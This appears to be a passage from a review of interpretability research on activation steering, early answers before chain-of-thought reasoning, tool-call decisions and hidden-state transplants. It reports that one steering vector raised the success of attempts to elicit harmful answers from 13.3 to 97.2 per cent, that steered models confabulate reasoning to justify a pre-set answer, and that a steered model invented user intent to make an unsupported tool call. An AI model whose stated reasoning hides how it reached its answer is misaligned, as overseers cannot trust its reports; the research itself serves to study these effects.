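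Results differ widely between formats, which the averages don't show. Stolfo and colleagues found a usable layer in all four models for highlighting parts of the text with asterisks, but for JSON without the written instruction, they found one only in Mistral. The JSON vector in Phi-3 does contain relevant information, since it raises the scores of tokens such as "[{" and "json". But a valid JSON object requires correct syntax throughout, and raising the scores of typical JSON tokens may not be enough to produce that.

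Heyman and Vandeputte changed how the strength varies during the response. They gave a model the same response with and without an instruction in the prompt, and measured the difference in its hidden states at each response token. The instruction changed the states strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas the original formula brings every token to the same value along u. They therefore trained a strength that depends on the hidden state at each token:

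h′ = h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, while w and b determine where to apply it. All three are trained to make compliant responses more probable. Without a written instruction, this edit to one layer raised compliance to between 55 and 66 per cent in the four models. Vectors trained for the same goal but added at a fixed strength reached only 11 to 19 per cent when applied at one layer, and 37 to 69 per cent when applied at every layer. At least for single-layer edits, which tokens are steered seems to matter as much as the direction of the vector.

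Heyman and Vandeputte also trained a version to reproduce the hidden states that the written instruction causes. With this version, the model's responses complied only 22 to 48 per cent of the time, and for several types of instruction the training barely brought the hidden states closer to the target. The edit that best imposes a format therefore differs from the one that best reproduces the instruction's effect inside the model.

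*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes another variant, which steers the states that the model has stored for the instruction's tokens. It can therefore only strengthen an instruction that is already in the prompt.

### Length: the vector shortens, but the prompt supplies the number

Stolfo and colleagues built a vector for brevity from 50 requests with and without additions such as "Be concise". Unlike the direction that Merzouk and colleagues took from a model's own runs, this one comes from the difference an instruction makes. They added it at layer 12 of Phi-3. One request was for a film plot with a dream, a fist fight and a superpower:

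| Strength | 0 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 324 | 228 | 203 | 81 | 23 |
| Sentences | 15 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

At strength 40, the single sentence contains the dream, the fight and the superpower, and ends with the heroine saving her village. The model compressed the plot instead of breaking off early, so in this case the vector did more than raise the score of the end token. A vector for wordiness made answers longer.

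They then gave 200 requests to Phi-3 with a written limit of one to five sentences. Adding the brevity vector at a strength of 20 significantly improved compliance with all five limits. But the vector was the same each time, so the model must have got the specific limit from the prompt.

A further test used a separate vector for each exact number of sentences from one to five. These vectors improved compliance significantly in four of the five cases, again with the written instruction present. A more informative test would combine the four-sentence vector with a written request for two sentences. Answers should move towards four sentences if the vector represents the number, and towards two if it mainly strengthens whatever instruction is in the prompt.

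Steering for brevity lowered the quality scores, and so did written length limits, because shorter answers usually cover less. Quality scores are therefore hard to compare unless the answers are about the same length.

### Why excluding a word is different from including one

Each word needs its own vector. Stolfo and colleagues computed these from 20 requests, often unrelated to the word. They tested the vectors in Phi-3 and the smaller Gemma on 86 prompts for including a word and 117 for excluding one. The inclusion vectors made both models use the word more often, with or without a written instruction.

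Their first exclusion vectors, made from instructions such as "do not use the word fish", often raised the score of the word they were meant to suppress. The instruction has to name the word, so subtracting the prompt without the instruction leaves a vector that represents fish. The part representing "do not" was evidently too weak to reverse this. For a few banned words, such as "hypothesis", the word was not among the tokens that the vector promoted most.

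Stolfo and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting the inclusion vector instead, which lowers the score of "fish" directly. In one example, they asked the model for instructions without the word "step". The unsteered model still wrote "By following these steps", while the steered model wrote "By following this comprehensive guide".

Exclusion is also harder because the model must avoid the word throughout the response, while inclusion requires only one use. If a word has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each of 20 sentences, about 64 per cent of responses will contain it. Halving that chance still leaves the word in about 40 per cent.

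A written ban is also less effective when the banned word is the natural one to use. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures how natural a word is by the probability that the model would begin its answer with it without the ban. Models violated the ban more often when this probability was higher.

Even so, a written ban can work much better than an internal edit. *Don't Say It!* (2026) tested whether a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model could describe a word without using certain others, as in the game Taboo. The model avoided the banned words 34.0 per cent of the time when the prompt did not mention the ban, 55.7 per cent when the researchers edited its sparse-autoencoder features, and 91.2 per cent when they stated the ban in the prompt.

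Steering with word vectors gives weak evidence about planning. In Phi-3, which has 32 layers, Stolfo and colleagues added the vectors at layer 24 to make the model include a word and subtracted them at layer 28 to make it exclude one. Vectors applied this late can directly change the word's score at each token, even if the model never represented the word in advance.

### Combining vectors and moving them to base models

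Stolfo and colleagues also steered Phi-3 with two vectors at once, adding each at the layer where it worked best because earlier researchers had little success merging vectors into one. Phi-3 followed both instructions better when they combined a format with brevity, or lower case with an excluded word. The instructions in these pairs don't conflict, but a vector for brevity and one for many highlighted sections might interfere with each other.

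Adding format vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma models to the base models improved compliance. In the smaller Gemma, these vectors worked better than vectors from the base model itself. The brevity vector also shortened the larger base model's answers. The base models must therefore already have later layers that respond to these directions, so instruction tuning probably did not create the whole mechanism. This makes it more plausible, but doesn't show, that a model also uses such directions when nobody specifies a format.

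### Distorted text that passes the check

A program checks most of these answers for compliance, and it may pass text that no reader would accept. For example, IFEval's test for sections doesn't check whether the sections have any content. One answer that Stolfo and colleagues steered towards capital letters was in capitals but kept repeating the same claims about a film villain's redemption.

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B one instruction in the system message, where developers set rules, and a contradictory one in the user's message. They then steered the model towards obeying the system message, using the average of four probe directions, each from a different pair of conflicting instructions.

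In one case about saving money, the system message required the present tense and the user asked for the past tense. The steered answer began "You will not be able to find any practical ways to save money" and continued in the future tense. The program checked mainly for past-tense verbs and treated their absence as the present tense, so it counted the answer as obeying the system message, even though the answer followed neither instruction and failed to address the question.

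In another case, the system message required the answer to begin with "Hello" and the user asked for "Greetings". The steered answer began with "Hello", but the model then wrote that it could not engage in conversation, and explained photosynthesis much more briefly than it had without steering.

At one setting with a different direction, the program scored 27.6 per cent of the answers as obeying the system message, although 98.3 per cent of them were repetition loops. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore added a quality filter and calculated compliance only among answers that passed. By this measure, their best edit raised compliance from 13.2 to 53.0 per cent. The filter follows fixed rules, so it may still pass a fluent answer in the wrong tense.

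This measure can also mislead if an edit ruins most of the text. If 90 of 100 answers are broken and 8 of the other 10 comply, the measure is still 80 per cent. Researchers therefore also need to report how many answers remain intact. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) reports the median length of the intact answers and a separate failure rate. Steering towards wordiness can cause more failures, and the failed answers are often unusually long.

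Researchers also need to verify automatic checks against the text. Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared samples of answers with the labels and revised 19 of their 41 pairs of checks. For tense, they suggest counting signs of the present tense instead of checking that the past tense is absent.

### Following an instruction and choosing without one

If a vector changes the format of a model's answers and leaves them otherwise intact, it can influence format, but the model may not rely on the same direction when it chooses a format without an instruction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* also examines whether a successful vector recreates a state that the model naturally uses.

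To test whether the model's own choice of a list uses the same direction as an instruction to write one, researchers would need a second vector, taken from prompts that don't mention format. They would match prompts by topic and type, then take the average state at the end of prompts the model answers with lists and subtract the average for those it answers in paragraphs. Let o be this vector and i the one from the instruction. Removing the part of o that lies along i, as in the rechecking test of the previous section, leaves o′. If adding o produces lists but adding o′ does not, the model's own choice and the instruction probably influence the response through a shared direction. A stronger test is to ablate i when the prompt doesn't mention format. If the model relies on that direction to choose a list, this should turn more of its lists into paragraphs than ablating a control direction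 does.

This comparison still appears to be missing for format, but Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, did the steering part of it for values such as achievement and tradition. They took one vector from responses in which a model expressed a value unprompted, and another from responses to a system message that told it to prioritise that value. They then removed the part the two vectors shared from each. The table shows how much the vectors raised the relevant value scores of Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over ten values and five languages.

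| Vector | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, shared part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, shared part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted and unprompted vectors overlap but are not interchangeable. When the part they share was removed, the unprompted vector lost most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the prompted vector kept most of its effect.

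The prompted vectors also contained a general push to comply. For each value, Han and colleagues subtracted the unprompted vector from the prompted one, and the ten results pointed in similar directions. Although the vectors came from prompts about values, adding the average of these results to Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful answers from 13.3 to 97.2 per cent on one benchmark. A vector for lists could contain a similar push. Researchers could reduce this risk by contrasting "use a bulleted list" with "write in paragraphs", so that both prompts contain an instruction.

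Han and colleagues averaged hidden states over whole responses, so their unprompted vectors represent values as the model expresses them. The comparison for format would have to use hidden states from the end of the prompt to test whether the model chooses a format before it starts writing.

### Asking a question, or writing six items instead of three

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) did take a direction from a model's own choice before the model wrote anything. The model could either answer a request or ask a clarifying question, a choice that changes the structure of a response more deeply than highlighting does. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its trained values, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise, and asked for clarification on 42 of them.

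Jalal-Kamali computed a difference of means from the hidden states at the end of the prompt for half of the requests, then added it at every token on the other half. The share of clarifying questions was 40 per cent without steering, and it rose steadily from 0 to 86 per cent as the steering strength increased from −12 to +12. The strongest edits were about as large as the hidden states, but a strength of −3 was enough to reduce the share to 16 per cent.

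Ablating the direction at all 80 layers reduced the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50. When the two halves of the requests were exchanged, the number fell from 23 to 5. Ablating a random direction instead left 19 and 23 questions. This is evidence that the model relies on the direction. The format experiments provide no such evidence. However, ablating a random direction usually removes much less from the hidden states than ablating one chosen for a large difference.

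The direction may represent that a request is unclear, rather than the model's decision to ask about it. A probe on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, which had not written any of the responses, predicted the larger model's choice with 72 per cent balanced accuracy (chance is 50), compared with 87 per cent for the best probe on the larger model. Some of the information therefore comes from the prompt, and the larger model's probe may do better only because that model represents the prompt in more detail.

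The number of steps or list items is harder to steer with these methods. Stolfo and colleagues averaged instructions for different numbers of bullet points into one vector, which can make bullet points more likely but cannot set their number. Heyman and Vandeputte point out that five of the format types they tested require a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single vector does not represent.

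To test the number of bullets separately from the list format, researchers could subtract the model's average state after "use three bullet points" from its average state after "use six", then add the difference to its state when it processes list requests that don't specify a number. The model should write more items while keeping the list format. If it splits the same advice into shorter bullets, the edit has changed the layout without adding content.

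## Changing the answer before the reasoning is written

A model asked whether the sentence "Lionel Messi shot a free throw" is plausible, and told to reason before it answers, may compute its answer before it writes the first step. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such early answers and tried to reverse them.

Cox and colleagues used five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from Gemma 2 and three from Qwen2.5. The prompts ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they applied a probe to the hidden state at the colon. The probe's direction w is a difference of means, the average hidden state when the final answer was "yes" minus the average when it was "no". They shuffled the order of the two options so that the probe had to predict the meaning of the answer rather than the letter A or B.

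They also changed the written reasoning in 50 correct responses per model and task. In one version they replaced it with "...", and in the other with a slightly altered copy that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models. The probe score is the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question.

| Task | Probe score (%) | Answers changed when the reasoning is removed (%) | Answers changed when the reasoning is wrong (%) |
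|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 99–100 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Does the conclusion follow from the description? | 69–88 | 0–20 | 18–40 |
| Is the action socially acceptable? | 99–100 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Is the sentence about sport plausible? | 81–96 | 10–52 | 16–54 |

The probes did worst on the logic task, where reasoning helped most, raising the larger Gemma's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. But Qwen2.5-3B kept all 50 of its logic answers when the reasoning was removed, although its probe scored only 69 per cent. Either the probe missed answers the model already had, or the model worked them out from the question only when it had to answer. So a model that keeps its answer without the reasoning did not necessarily have that answer at the colon.

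### Steering towards the opposite answer

To reverse an answer, Cox and colleagues added αw at the layer where the probe did best. They started from questions the model had answered correctly and pushed towards the other answer, raising the strength α from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. A strength of 1 covers the distance between the average "no" state and the average "yes" state, so all of these edits were larger than the natural difference between the two.

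They added the vector at every token the model generated but not at the colon, where the probe had read the early answer from the hidden state. That state therefore never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses it.

In all 20 combinations of model and task, pushing along the probe direction flipped more answers than pushing equally far along a random orthogonal direction. The orthogonal pushes also flipped many answers, generally levelling off near 50 per cent. Cox and colleagues expected this, because a model too damaged to reason will guess, and a guess between two options differs from the original answer half the time. A flip rate of 40 per cent is therefore weak evidence of a targeted effect. Guessing can't explain a rate of 90 per cent, but a damaged model that always answers "yes" could produce one if the original answers were "no". The probe direction also flipped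 answers from "yes" to "no", which a model that always answers "yes" would not do.

The advantage over the control was largest in the two biggest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5-7B. This was because the orthogonal pushes had less effect in those models, not because the probe direction was unusually effective. Larger models therefore seem to tolerate arbitrary disturbance better.

Strong steering also produced responses from which no answer could be extracted. Cox and colleagues left out any setting with fewer than 20 readable answers and stopped raising the strength when none were readable, which ended most of the sweeps early. The flip rates count only readable answers, so at high strengths they cover only some of the responses.

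The method failed on a reasoning model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Probes on its states did considerably worse than on the other models except on anachronisms, where they scored above 90 per cent, and steering flipped hardly any more answers than the orthogonal baseline. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models work out most answers during the reasoning. That may not explain why steering also failed on anachronisms, where the probes could easily read the answer early. GPT-OSS may also need a different way of steering because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components.

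### Invented support and conclusions that don't follow

In the Messi example, the unsteered model correctly answers that the sentence is implausible. When steered towards "yes" at a strength of 8, the model writes that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and concludes that the sentence is plausible. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when the reasoning contains a false premise and the conclusion follows from it.

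They contrast it with non-entailment, where the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow. One question states that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand and asks whether "Limes is the cheapest" is plausible. The steered model repeats that limes are the cheapest but then answers that the statement is implausible.

Confabulation looks like the model planning backward from its answer, but the push may instead have made the model more willing to write that Messi plays basketball. "Plausible" would then be the correct conclusion from what it had written, and the answer would have come after the reasoning, as it appears to.

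This second account can't explain the non-entailment cases, such as the one about limes, because the reasoning there does not lead to the answer. However, the steering was still active when the model wrote its last line. It couldn't favour a letter directly, because the order of the options varied, but it could make the model judge the statement implausible when it chose. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and propose stopping the steering before the final answer. If the limes answer still flips, something in the earlier hidden states must have carried the change. For the Messi case, researchers could give the steered reasoning to the unsteered model. If that model also answers "yes", the false premise is enough to explain the flip.

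Cox and colleagues also argue that confabulation is evidence against general damage, since a model has to reason well to choose a falsehood that supports its conclusion. This is reasonable for clear cases of confabulation, but those may be a minority. An AI judge sorted the steered responses, and the published check of its consistency covers a random sample of 200. In the first round, the judge found that more than half of these (108) were incoherent, with false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. It classed another 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. The share of incoherent reasoning grew with the steering strength.

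### From "an eye" to "a heart"

In their noun questions, Maar and colleagues steered the model at a single token before it wrote anything, which avoids the problem of steering that is still active at the end. They paired nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and collected questions that suggest one noun without naming it. They computed the difference of means using 13 questions for each noun, multiplied it by 1.5 and added it at one token at or near the end of the question. In most of the 23 models, steering worked best at the question's last word, in a middle layer.

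On questions about eyes, steering made the model write "heart" only a fraction as often as it does when the question calls for that word. Steering worked better on questions that suit both nouns, such as "What large mammal is endangered?" for "elephant" and "whale", but the model still wrote the target noun less often than when the question calls for it.

The article shifted to fit the new noun in all 23 models. This is stronger evidence of a plan than the change of noun, because the edit could have changed the noun just by raising the score of "heart" at the point where the model has to name an organ. The article comes before the noun, so its shift suggests backward planning as well.

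However, questions about hearts and questions about eyes differ in the next word ("a" or "an") as well as in the noun, so the steering vector may contain the article itself. The model would then write "a" first, and "eye" would no longer fit. Steering between two nouns that take the same article would show how much of the change in the noun remains without a change of article.

Maar and colleagues used a different control in a small version of the is/are task with Gemma 3 27B. One question asked how many of 7 keys were left after 4 were lost. Steering at the question mark towards an answer of one made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of completions and "1" in 58 per cent. When Maar and colleagues supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so the verb alone can't explain the change in the number.

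Steering worked unusually well on that question. Over the whole test set, steering from three to one changed the number in only 9 per cent of cases. Steering from one to three changed "is" to "are" in 53 per cent of cases but never changed the number to 3. An early word can therefore change while the answer stays the same, so a test should require both to change in the same response.

### Whether to call a tool

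Many reasoning models can either reply in words or call an external tool, such as a weather service. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. A probe applied just before the first thinking token separated the prompts that would end in a call from those that wouldn't, scoring above 90 per cent with both models on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL.

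They then steered the model by adding the difference of means from that position, both while it read the prompt and while it wrote. The highest strength was 12 times that difference, or 30 times for GLM on BFCL, where the hidden states are much larger. The table shows how many of 100 new examples changed at the highest strength.

| Model and benchmark | Call removed, with thinking (%) | Call removed, no thinking (%) | Call added, with thinking (%) | Call added, no thinking (%) |
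|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 18 | 62 | 29 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 20 | 53 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | not available | 21 | not available |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | not available | 79 | not available |

At a strength of 4, the same edits changed between 6 and 16 per cent of Qwen's decisions with thinking. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a true/false direction from a logic task, and no decisions changed. This control is much cleaner than the orthogonal one on the yes/no tasks, perhaps partly because a damaged model doesn't produce a valid tool call by guessing.

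The steered reasoning often included a made-up justification. In one example, a user said "play baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noticed the same problem, reasoned that the user might want the song anyway, and set the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen's 62 added calls on When2Call, and attributed 53 of them to invented facts, values or intentions. Some invention is unavoidable, because a model that calls a tool without the required details has to make them up. When Qwen dropped a call instead, the judges mostly found longer hesitation. In one case, it deliberated over whether "Pleasanton" needed a state after it, then asked the user.

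Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as a sign that the reasoning justifies a choice the model has already made. The table contains some evidence against that view, because switching off the reasoning should make little difference if it only justified the choice. In three of the four comparisons, the same push changed about twice as many decisions with thinking as without it. The reasoning seems to amplify the push, either because the model draws conclusions from its own biased text or because thinking gives the vector more tokens to act on.

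The unsteered model's reasoning was also longer, on average, for the decisions that flipped. For added calls on When2Call, Qwen's original reasoning averaged 420 tokens where the decision later flipped and 158 where it did not. Reasoning was longer for flipped decisions in all eight comparisons, though the difference was negligible in one. Longer reasoning may mean that the model was less certain at the start. If so, the early state is better described as a leaning of varying strength than as a decision.

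### Fixed in advance, or open to revision

If the model fixes its answer before it reasons, the content of the reasoning shouldn't affect that answer. If the model only leans toward an answer at first, good or bad reasoning should be able to change it, more easily when the leaning is weak.

Much of the evidence that the answer is fixed early comes from interrupting the reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped Qwen3 models after every sentence and made them answer at once. The 4-billion-parameter model changed its answer in only 32 per cent of queries, and wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. About half of the multiple-choice answers never changed, and the choice of tool rarely changed. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, in five models, 41 to 52 per cent of the reasoning came after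 the model first reached its final answer. This figure may be somewhat too high, because it counts from the first trial answer that matches the final one, and a match can happen by luck.

Decisions to refuse a request are similarly stable. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, could predict refusal from the state at the first thinking token in four open models, with probe scores of 84 to 95 per cent. They also cut the thinking off after its first fifth and sampled eight final responses from each fragment, which nearly always agreed. But since these responses shared the same fragment, the model could have decided during that first fifth. The usual outcome was the same with and without thinking for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts. It changed for the other 3 to 30 per cent, which suggests that the decision is not always fixed beforehand.

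The wording of the reasoning can also be a poor guide to the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared 71 pairs of responses in which a model reached opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in these pairs was 96 per cent as similar as the reasoning in pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports that models often give the same wrong answer after full reasoning as they do without reasoning. The early answer may have persisted, or a mistaken belief may have led the model to the same error twice by separate routes.

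However, models that kept 86 to 98 per cent of their anachronism answers without any reasoning changed more than half of them when Cox and colleagues supplied reasoning that pointed the other way, even though these answers were almost perfectly readable at the colon. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that the model forms them early but can still drop them.

How early the answer can be predicted also depends on the difficulty of the question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B through their reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, they could predict the final answer accurately almost from the start. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, their predictions began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Backtracking and sudden realisations occurred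 almost exclusively in responses where the predicted answer also shifted a lot, so at least some visible changes of mind accompany real ones.

Such changes don't necessarily improve the answer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found them in a minority of reasoning traces, and in most settings those traces were less accurate than the rest. Hard problems probably cause both the changes and the errors, so the lower accuracy is weak evidence about whether a change helps on a given problem.

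The idea that a model starts with a leaning that reasoning can revise explains more of these results than the idea that it starts with a fixed answer. It explains answers that hardly ever change, such as the choice of a tool, as strong leanings, and it also explains the results for the science questions and the reversed anachronisms. But it fits almost any result unless researchers measure the strength of the leaning beforehand. They could measure it with the probe's score, then steer the model towards the wrong answer at the prompt-end position only and let it reason without further interference. If reasoning can revise a leaning, the model should return to the right answer more often on the logic task, where reasoning adds most to its accuracy, than on the social task, where it adds almost nothing. If the answer is fixed, edits that shift the probe's score equally should produce no such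 difference between the tasks.

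## Moving one hidden state into another context

In the experiments so far, researchers edited hidden states while the model was answering the original prompt, so the model could still get information from that prompt. A transplant removes the original prompt. Researchers take one hidden state from just before the model writes some text, insert it at the same layer while the model processes an unrelated prompt, and let the model continue. If the model then produces the text it was about to write in the first run, the transplanted state must have supplied the information, because nothing else in the new context would lead to that text.

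### "New York City" from a single state

The method goes back to *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. The model continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Pal and colleagues copy the hidden state at "in" and use it to replace the hidden state at the last token of another prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about". If the model now writes "New York City", the state at "in" carried information about more than the next token, "New".

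The transplanted state can affect later tokens only through attention in the layers above it. A state placed after the last layer can therefore produce "New", but it can affect "York" only through the output word "New". In line with this, accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer, while accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle layers.

Pal and colleagues compared four methods:

- *Linear readout to tokens.* A linear map predicts the scores of a later token directly from the state.
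- *Linear readout to a state.* A linear map predicts the last-layer state at a later position, and the model's own output stage turns this into a token.
- *Fixed-prompt transplant.* The state goes into one of four generic prompts.
- *Learned-prompt transplant.* The state goes into a prompt of ten trained vectors that need not correspond to any words.

The table gives *Future Lens*'s results for each method at its best layer. Accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the method's top token matched GPT-J's. "One ahead" means one token beyond the next, such as "York".

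| Method | One ahead | Two ahead | Three ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout to tokens | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear readout to a state | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Fixed-prompt transplant | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Learned-prompt transplant | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

Oddly, the fixed-prompt transplant gets better at predicting tokens further ahead, probably because Pal and colleagues added the original run's earlier tokens to the new prompt before testing a later one. When the model has to produce "City", for example, the prompt already contains "New York". The linear readouts get only the hidden state, so the comparison is unfair to them, especially at two and three tokens ahead.

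At one token ahead, the fixed-prompt transplant barely beats the 20.1 per cent scored by a baseline that uses only how often pairs of tokens occur together. The "New York City" example therefore illustrates the method well, but its success is not typical.

The test positions were also favourable, because Pal and colleagues kept only those where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Even at these positions, the learned prompt's accuracy one token ahead rose with the model's confidence, from 26 per cent where confidence was below 30 per cent to 95 per cent where it was above 90 per cent. Accuracy was no higher on names of several tokens (44 per cent), so the results do not depend on names that the model might store as single units.

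### Why a learned prompt helps, and what it costs

One of the fixed prompts asks the model to "tell me more about" something and ends with an opening quotation mark, so a topic would normally come next. Many of the transplanted states come from the middle of a sentence or word and do not fit there. When the original context ended in a lower-case token without a space before it, usually a piece of a word, accuracy at layer 14 was 9 per cent with the fixed prompts and 33 per cent with the learned prompt.

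Pal and colleagues trained the learned prompt by freezing the model and adjusting its ten prompt vectors on 10,000 examples until the transplanted run's predictions came close to the original run's. The prompt can bring out information that is in the state but that has little effect in an ordinary sentence.

Training the prompt also makes success harder to interpret, a problem it shares with powerful probes. The prompt is the same for every example, so it cannot store the individual answers. But it might lead the model to work out something that the original run had not yet done. For example, if the state contains only "Madison Square Garden" and the fact that a location comes next, the prompt might make the model look up the city.

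Researchers could measure the prompt's own contribution by training a second prompt in the same way, with the same earlier tokens but no transplanted hidden state. The token-pair baseline partly serves this purpose for predictions one token ahead, but Pal and colleagues had no equivalent for two or three tokens ahead.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) includes another useful check. Its method uses the source text to generate candidate phrases, then ranks them by how well they match a hidden state. The ranking could therefore look sensible whatever the state contained. To test this, the researchers keep the candidates fixed and swap in a different state. The ranking should change if it depends on the state.

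### From single tokens to a paragraph

Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) generalised the transplant in a framework called Patchscopes, in which researchers move a hidden state into a prompt designed to make the model express the state's content in words. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues built on this approach in *Parascopes* (2025) to find out how much of an upcoming paragraph they could recover.

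They had Llama-3.2-3B generate roughly a million texts. A typical prompt asked for an article with a given title, a few topics and an approximate length. They then took the hidden states from many layers at the paragraph-break token, where the model has finished one paragraph but not started the next. They turned these states into text in two ways.

The first, Continuation ParaScope, needs no training. Pochinkov and colleagues give the model a new context that contains only a start-of-text marker and a paragraph break. They replace the states at this break, in every layer, with those from the original run and let the model write up to 128 tokens.

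The second, TAE ParaScope, uses SONAR, a text autoencoder that compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers and can turn them back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map on 100,000 paragraphs to predict the next paragraph's SONAR vector from what the last 12 layers add at the paragraph break. SONAR then decodes this vector into text without using the original model, so the method is a probe with readable output.

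An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, compared the results with the real paragraph. Its rubric included these scales, with an additional score of −1 for subject or detail when there was nothing to compare:

| Score | Subject | Detail | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated, such as corporate law and particle physics | No overlap | Mismatched |
| 1 | Vaguely similar field, such as biology and physics | Basic details in common | Similar register, formality and sentiment |
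| 2 | Related domain, such as history and archaeology | Some supporting facts in common | – |
| 3 | Same subject, such as the ancient Mayans | Precise details in common | – |
| 4 | Identical focus, such as ancient Mayan architecture | – | – |

Pochinkov and colleagues focused on subject and detail. They also measured the similarity of text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a passage. For comparison, they had the model write from a blank context, from a blank context plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph, and from the full preceding text.

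| Measure | Transplant | SONAR map | First tokens of the real paragraph | Full preceding text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.50 (5 tokens) | 0.82 |
| Subject score of 2 or more (%) | 43 | 76 | 51 (10 tokens) | 99 |
| Detail score of 2 or more (%) | 15 | 3 | 17 (5 tokens) | 79 |

The blank context had a similarity of 0.20 and scored at least 2 on subject in 4 per cent of cases, so both methods recover some information about the coming text. Pochinkov and colleagues estimate that it is equivalent to about five tokens of that text, but the figure depends on the measure. The SONAR map scores higher than ten real tokens on subject and well below five on detail. Five tokens can also reveal very different amounts. "Understanding your migraine triggers is" reveals the subject, while "In conclusion, the concept of" reveals only that the text is ending.

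One real paragraph described a poetry conference in Toronto in 2015. The SONAR map produced text about a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019, so the subject was right but the details were invented. The transplant produced a description of a conference with blanks for the year, date, location and field. In another example, the transplant's text and the real paragraph both began "In conclusion, the concept of", but one was about nothingness and the other about meritocracy. A hidden state can therefore contain information about the kind of paragraph that comes next without specifying its topic.

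Pochinkov and colleagues also tried to recover an outline of the whole response from the states at the line break after the prompt, using another map to SONAR. The recovered outlines matched the subject at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, but only 24 per cent shared even minimal detail. One outline that should have been about the extinct human species *Homo floresiensis* was about small dinosaurs. The prompts already listed the topics, so a subject match is very weak evidence that the model had planned the structure of its response.

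### The coming paragraph or the preceding one

Consecutive paragraphs usually share a subject, so a state that represents only "this article is about migraines" would score well on the subject of the next paragraph, even if it contained nothing specific to that paragraph. Comparison with the blank context can't rule this out, because the blank context also lacks the article's subject. A better baseline is the score of another paragraph from the same article against the real next paragraph. Only information that a readout recovers beyond this baseline is specific to the next paragraph.

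Another test changes the subject at the break and compares the recovered text with both paragraphs. Pochinkov and colleagues did this in Gemma 2 9B with 20 pairs of topics, transplanting the states from tokens around the break. Similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it, when the model had begun writing about the new topic. In one example, where the text moved from blockchain to Mayan architecture, similarity to the blockchain paragraph fell from about 0.5 before the break to about 0.25 at the break. The states at the break therefore contain more than a summary of the preceding paragraph.

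In a related test, Pochinkov and colleagues prompted a model to write 50 words on cleaning a house, then 50 on either kidney disease or monster trucks. At the paragraph break, they combined the lower-layer activations from one run with the upper-layer activations from the other. The choice of second topic depended mainly on layers 25 to 35 of the model's 42. Both runs began with a paragraph on cleaning, so a summary of that paragraph could not explain the difference in topic.

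These tests don't distinguish a plan from a copy of the instructions. The prompt names the second topic, so the model can retrieve it through attention when it reaches the break. When Pochinkov and colleagues inserted a break five tokens early, the recovered text's similarity to the second paragraph was 0.45, compared with 0.62 at the natural break. This suggests that the break itself can cause the model to retrieve the next topic, although the effect varied widely and did not hold generally.

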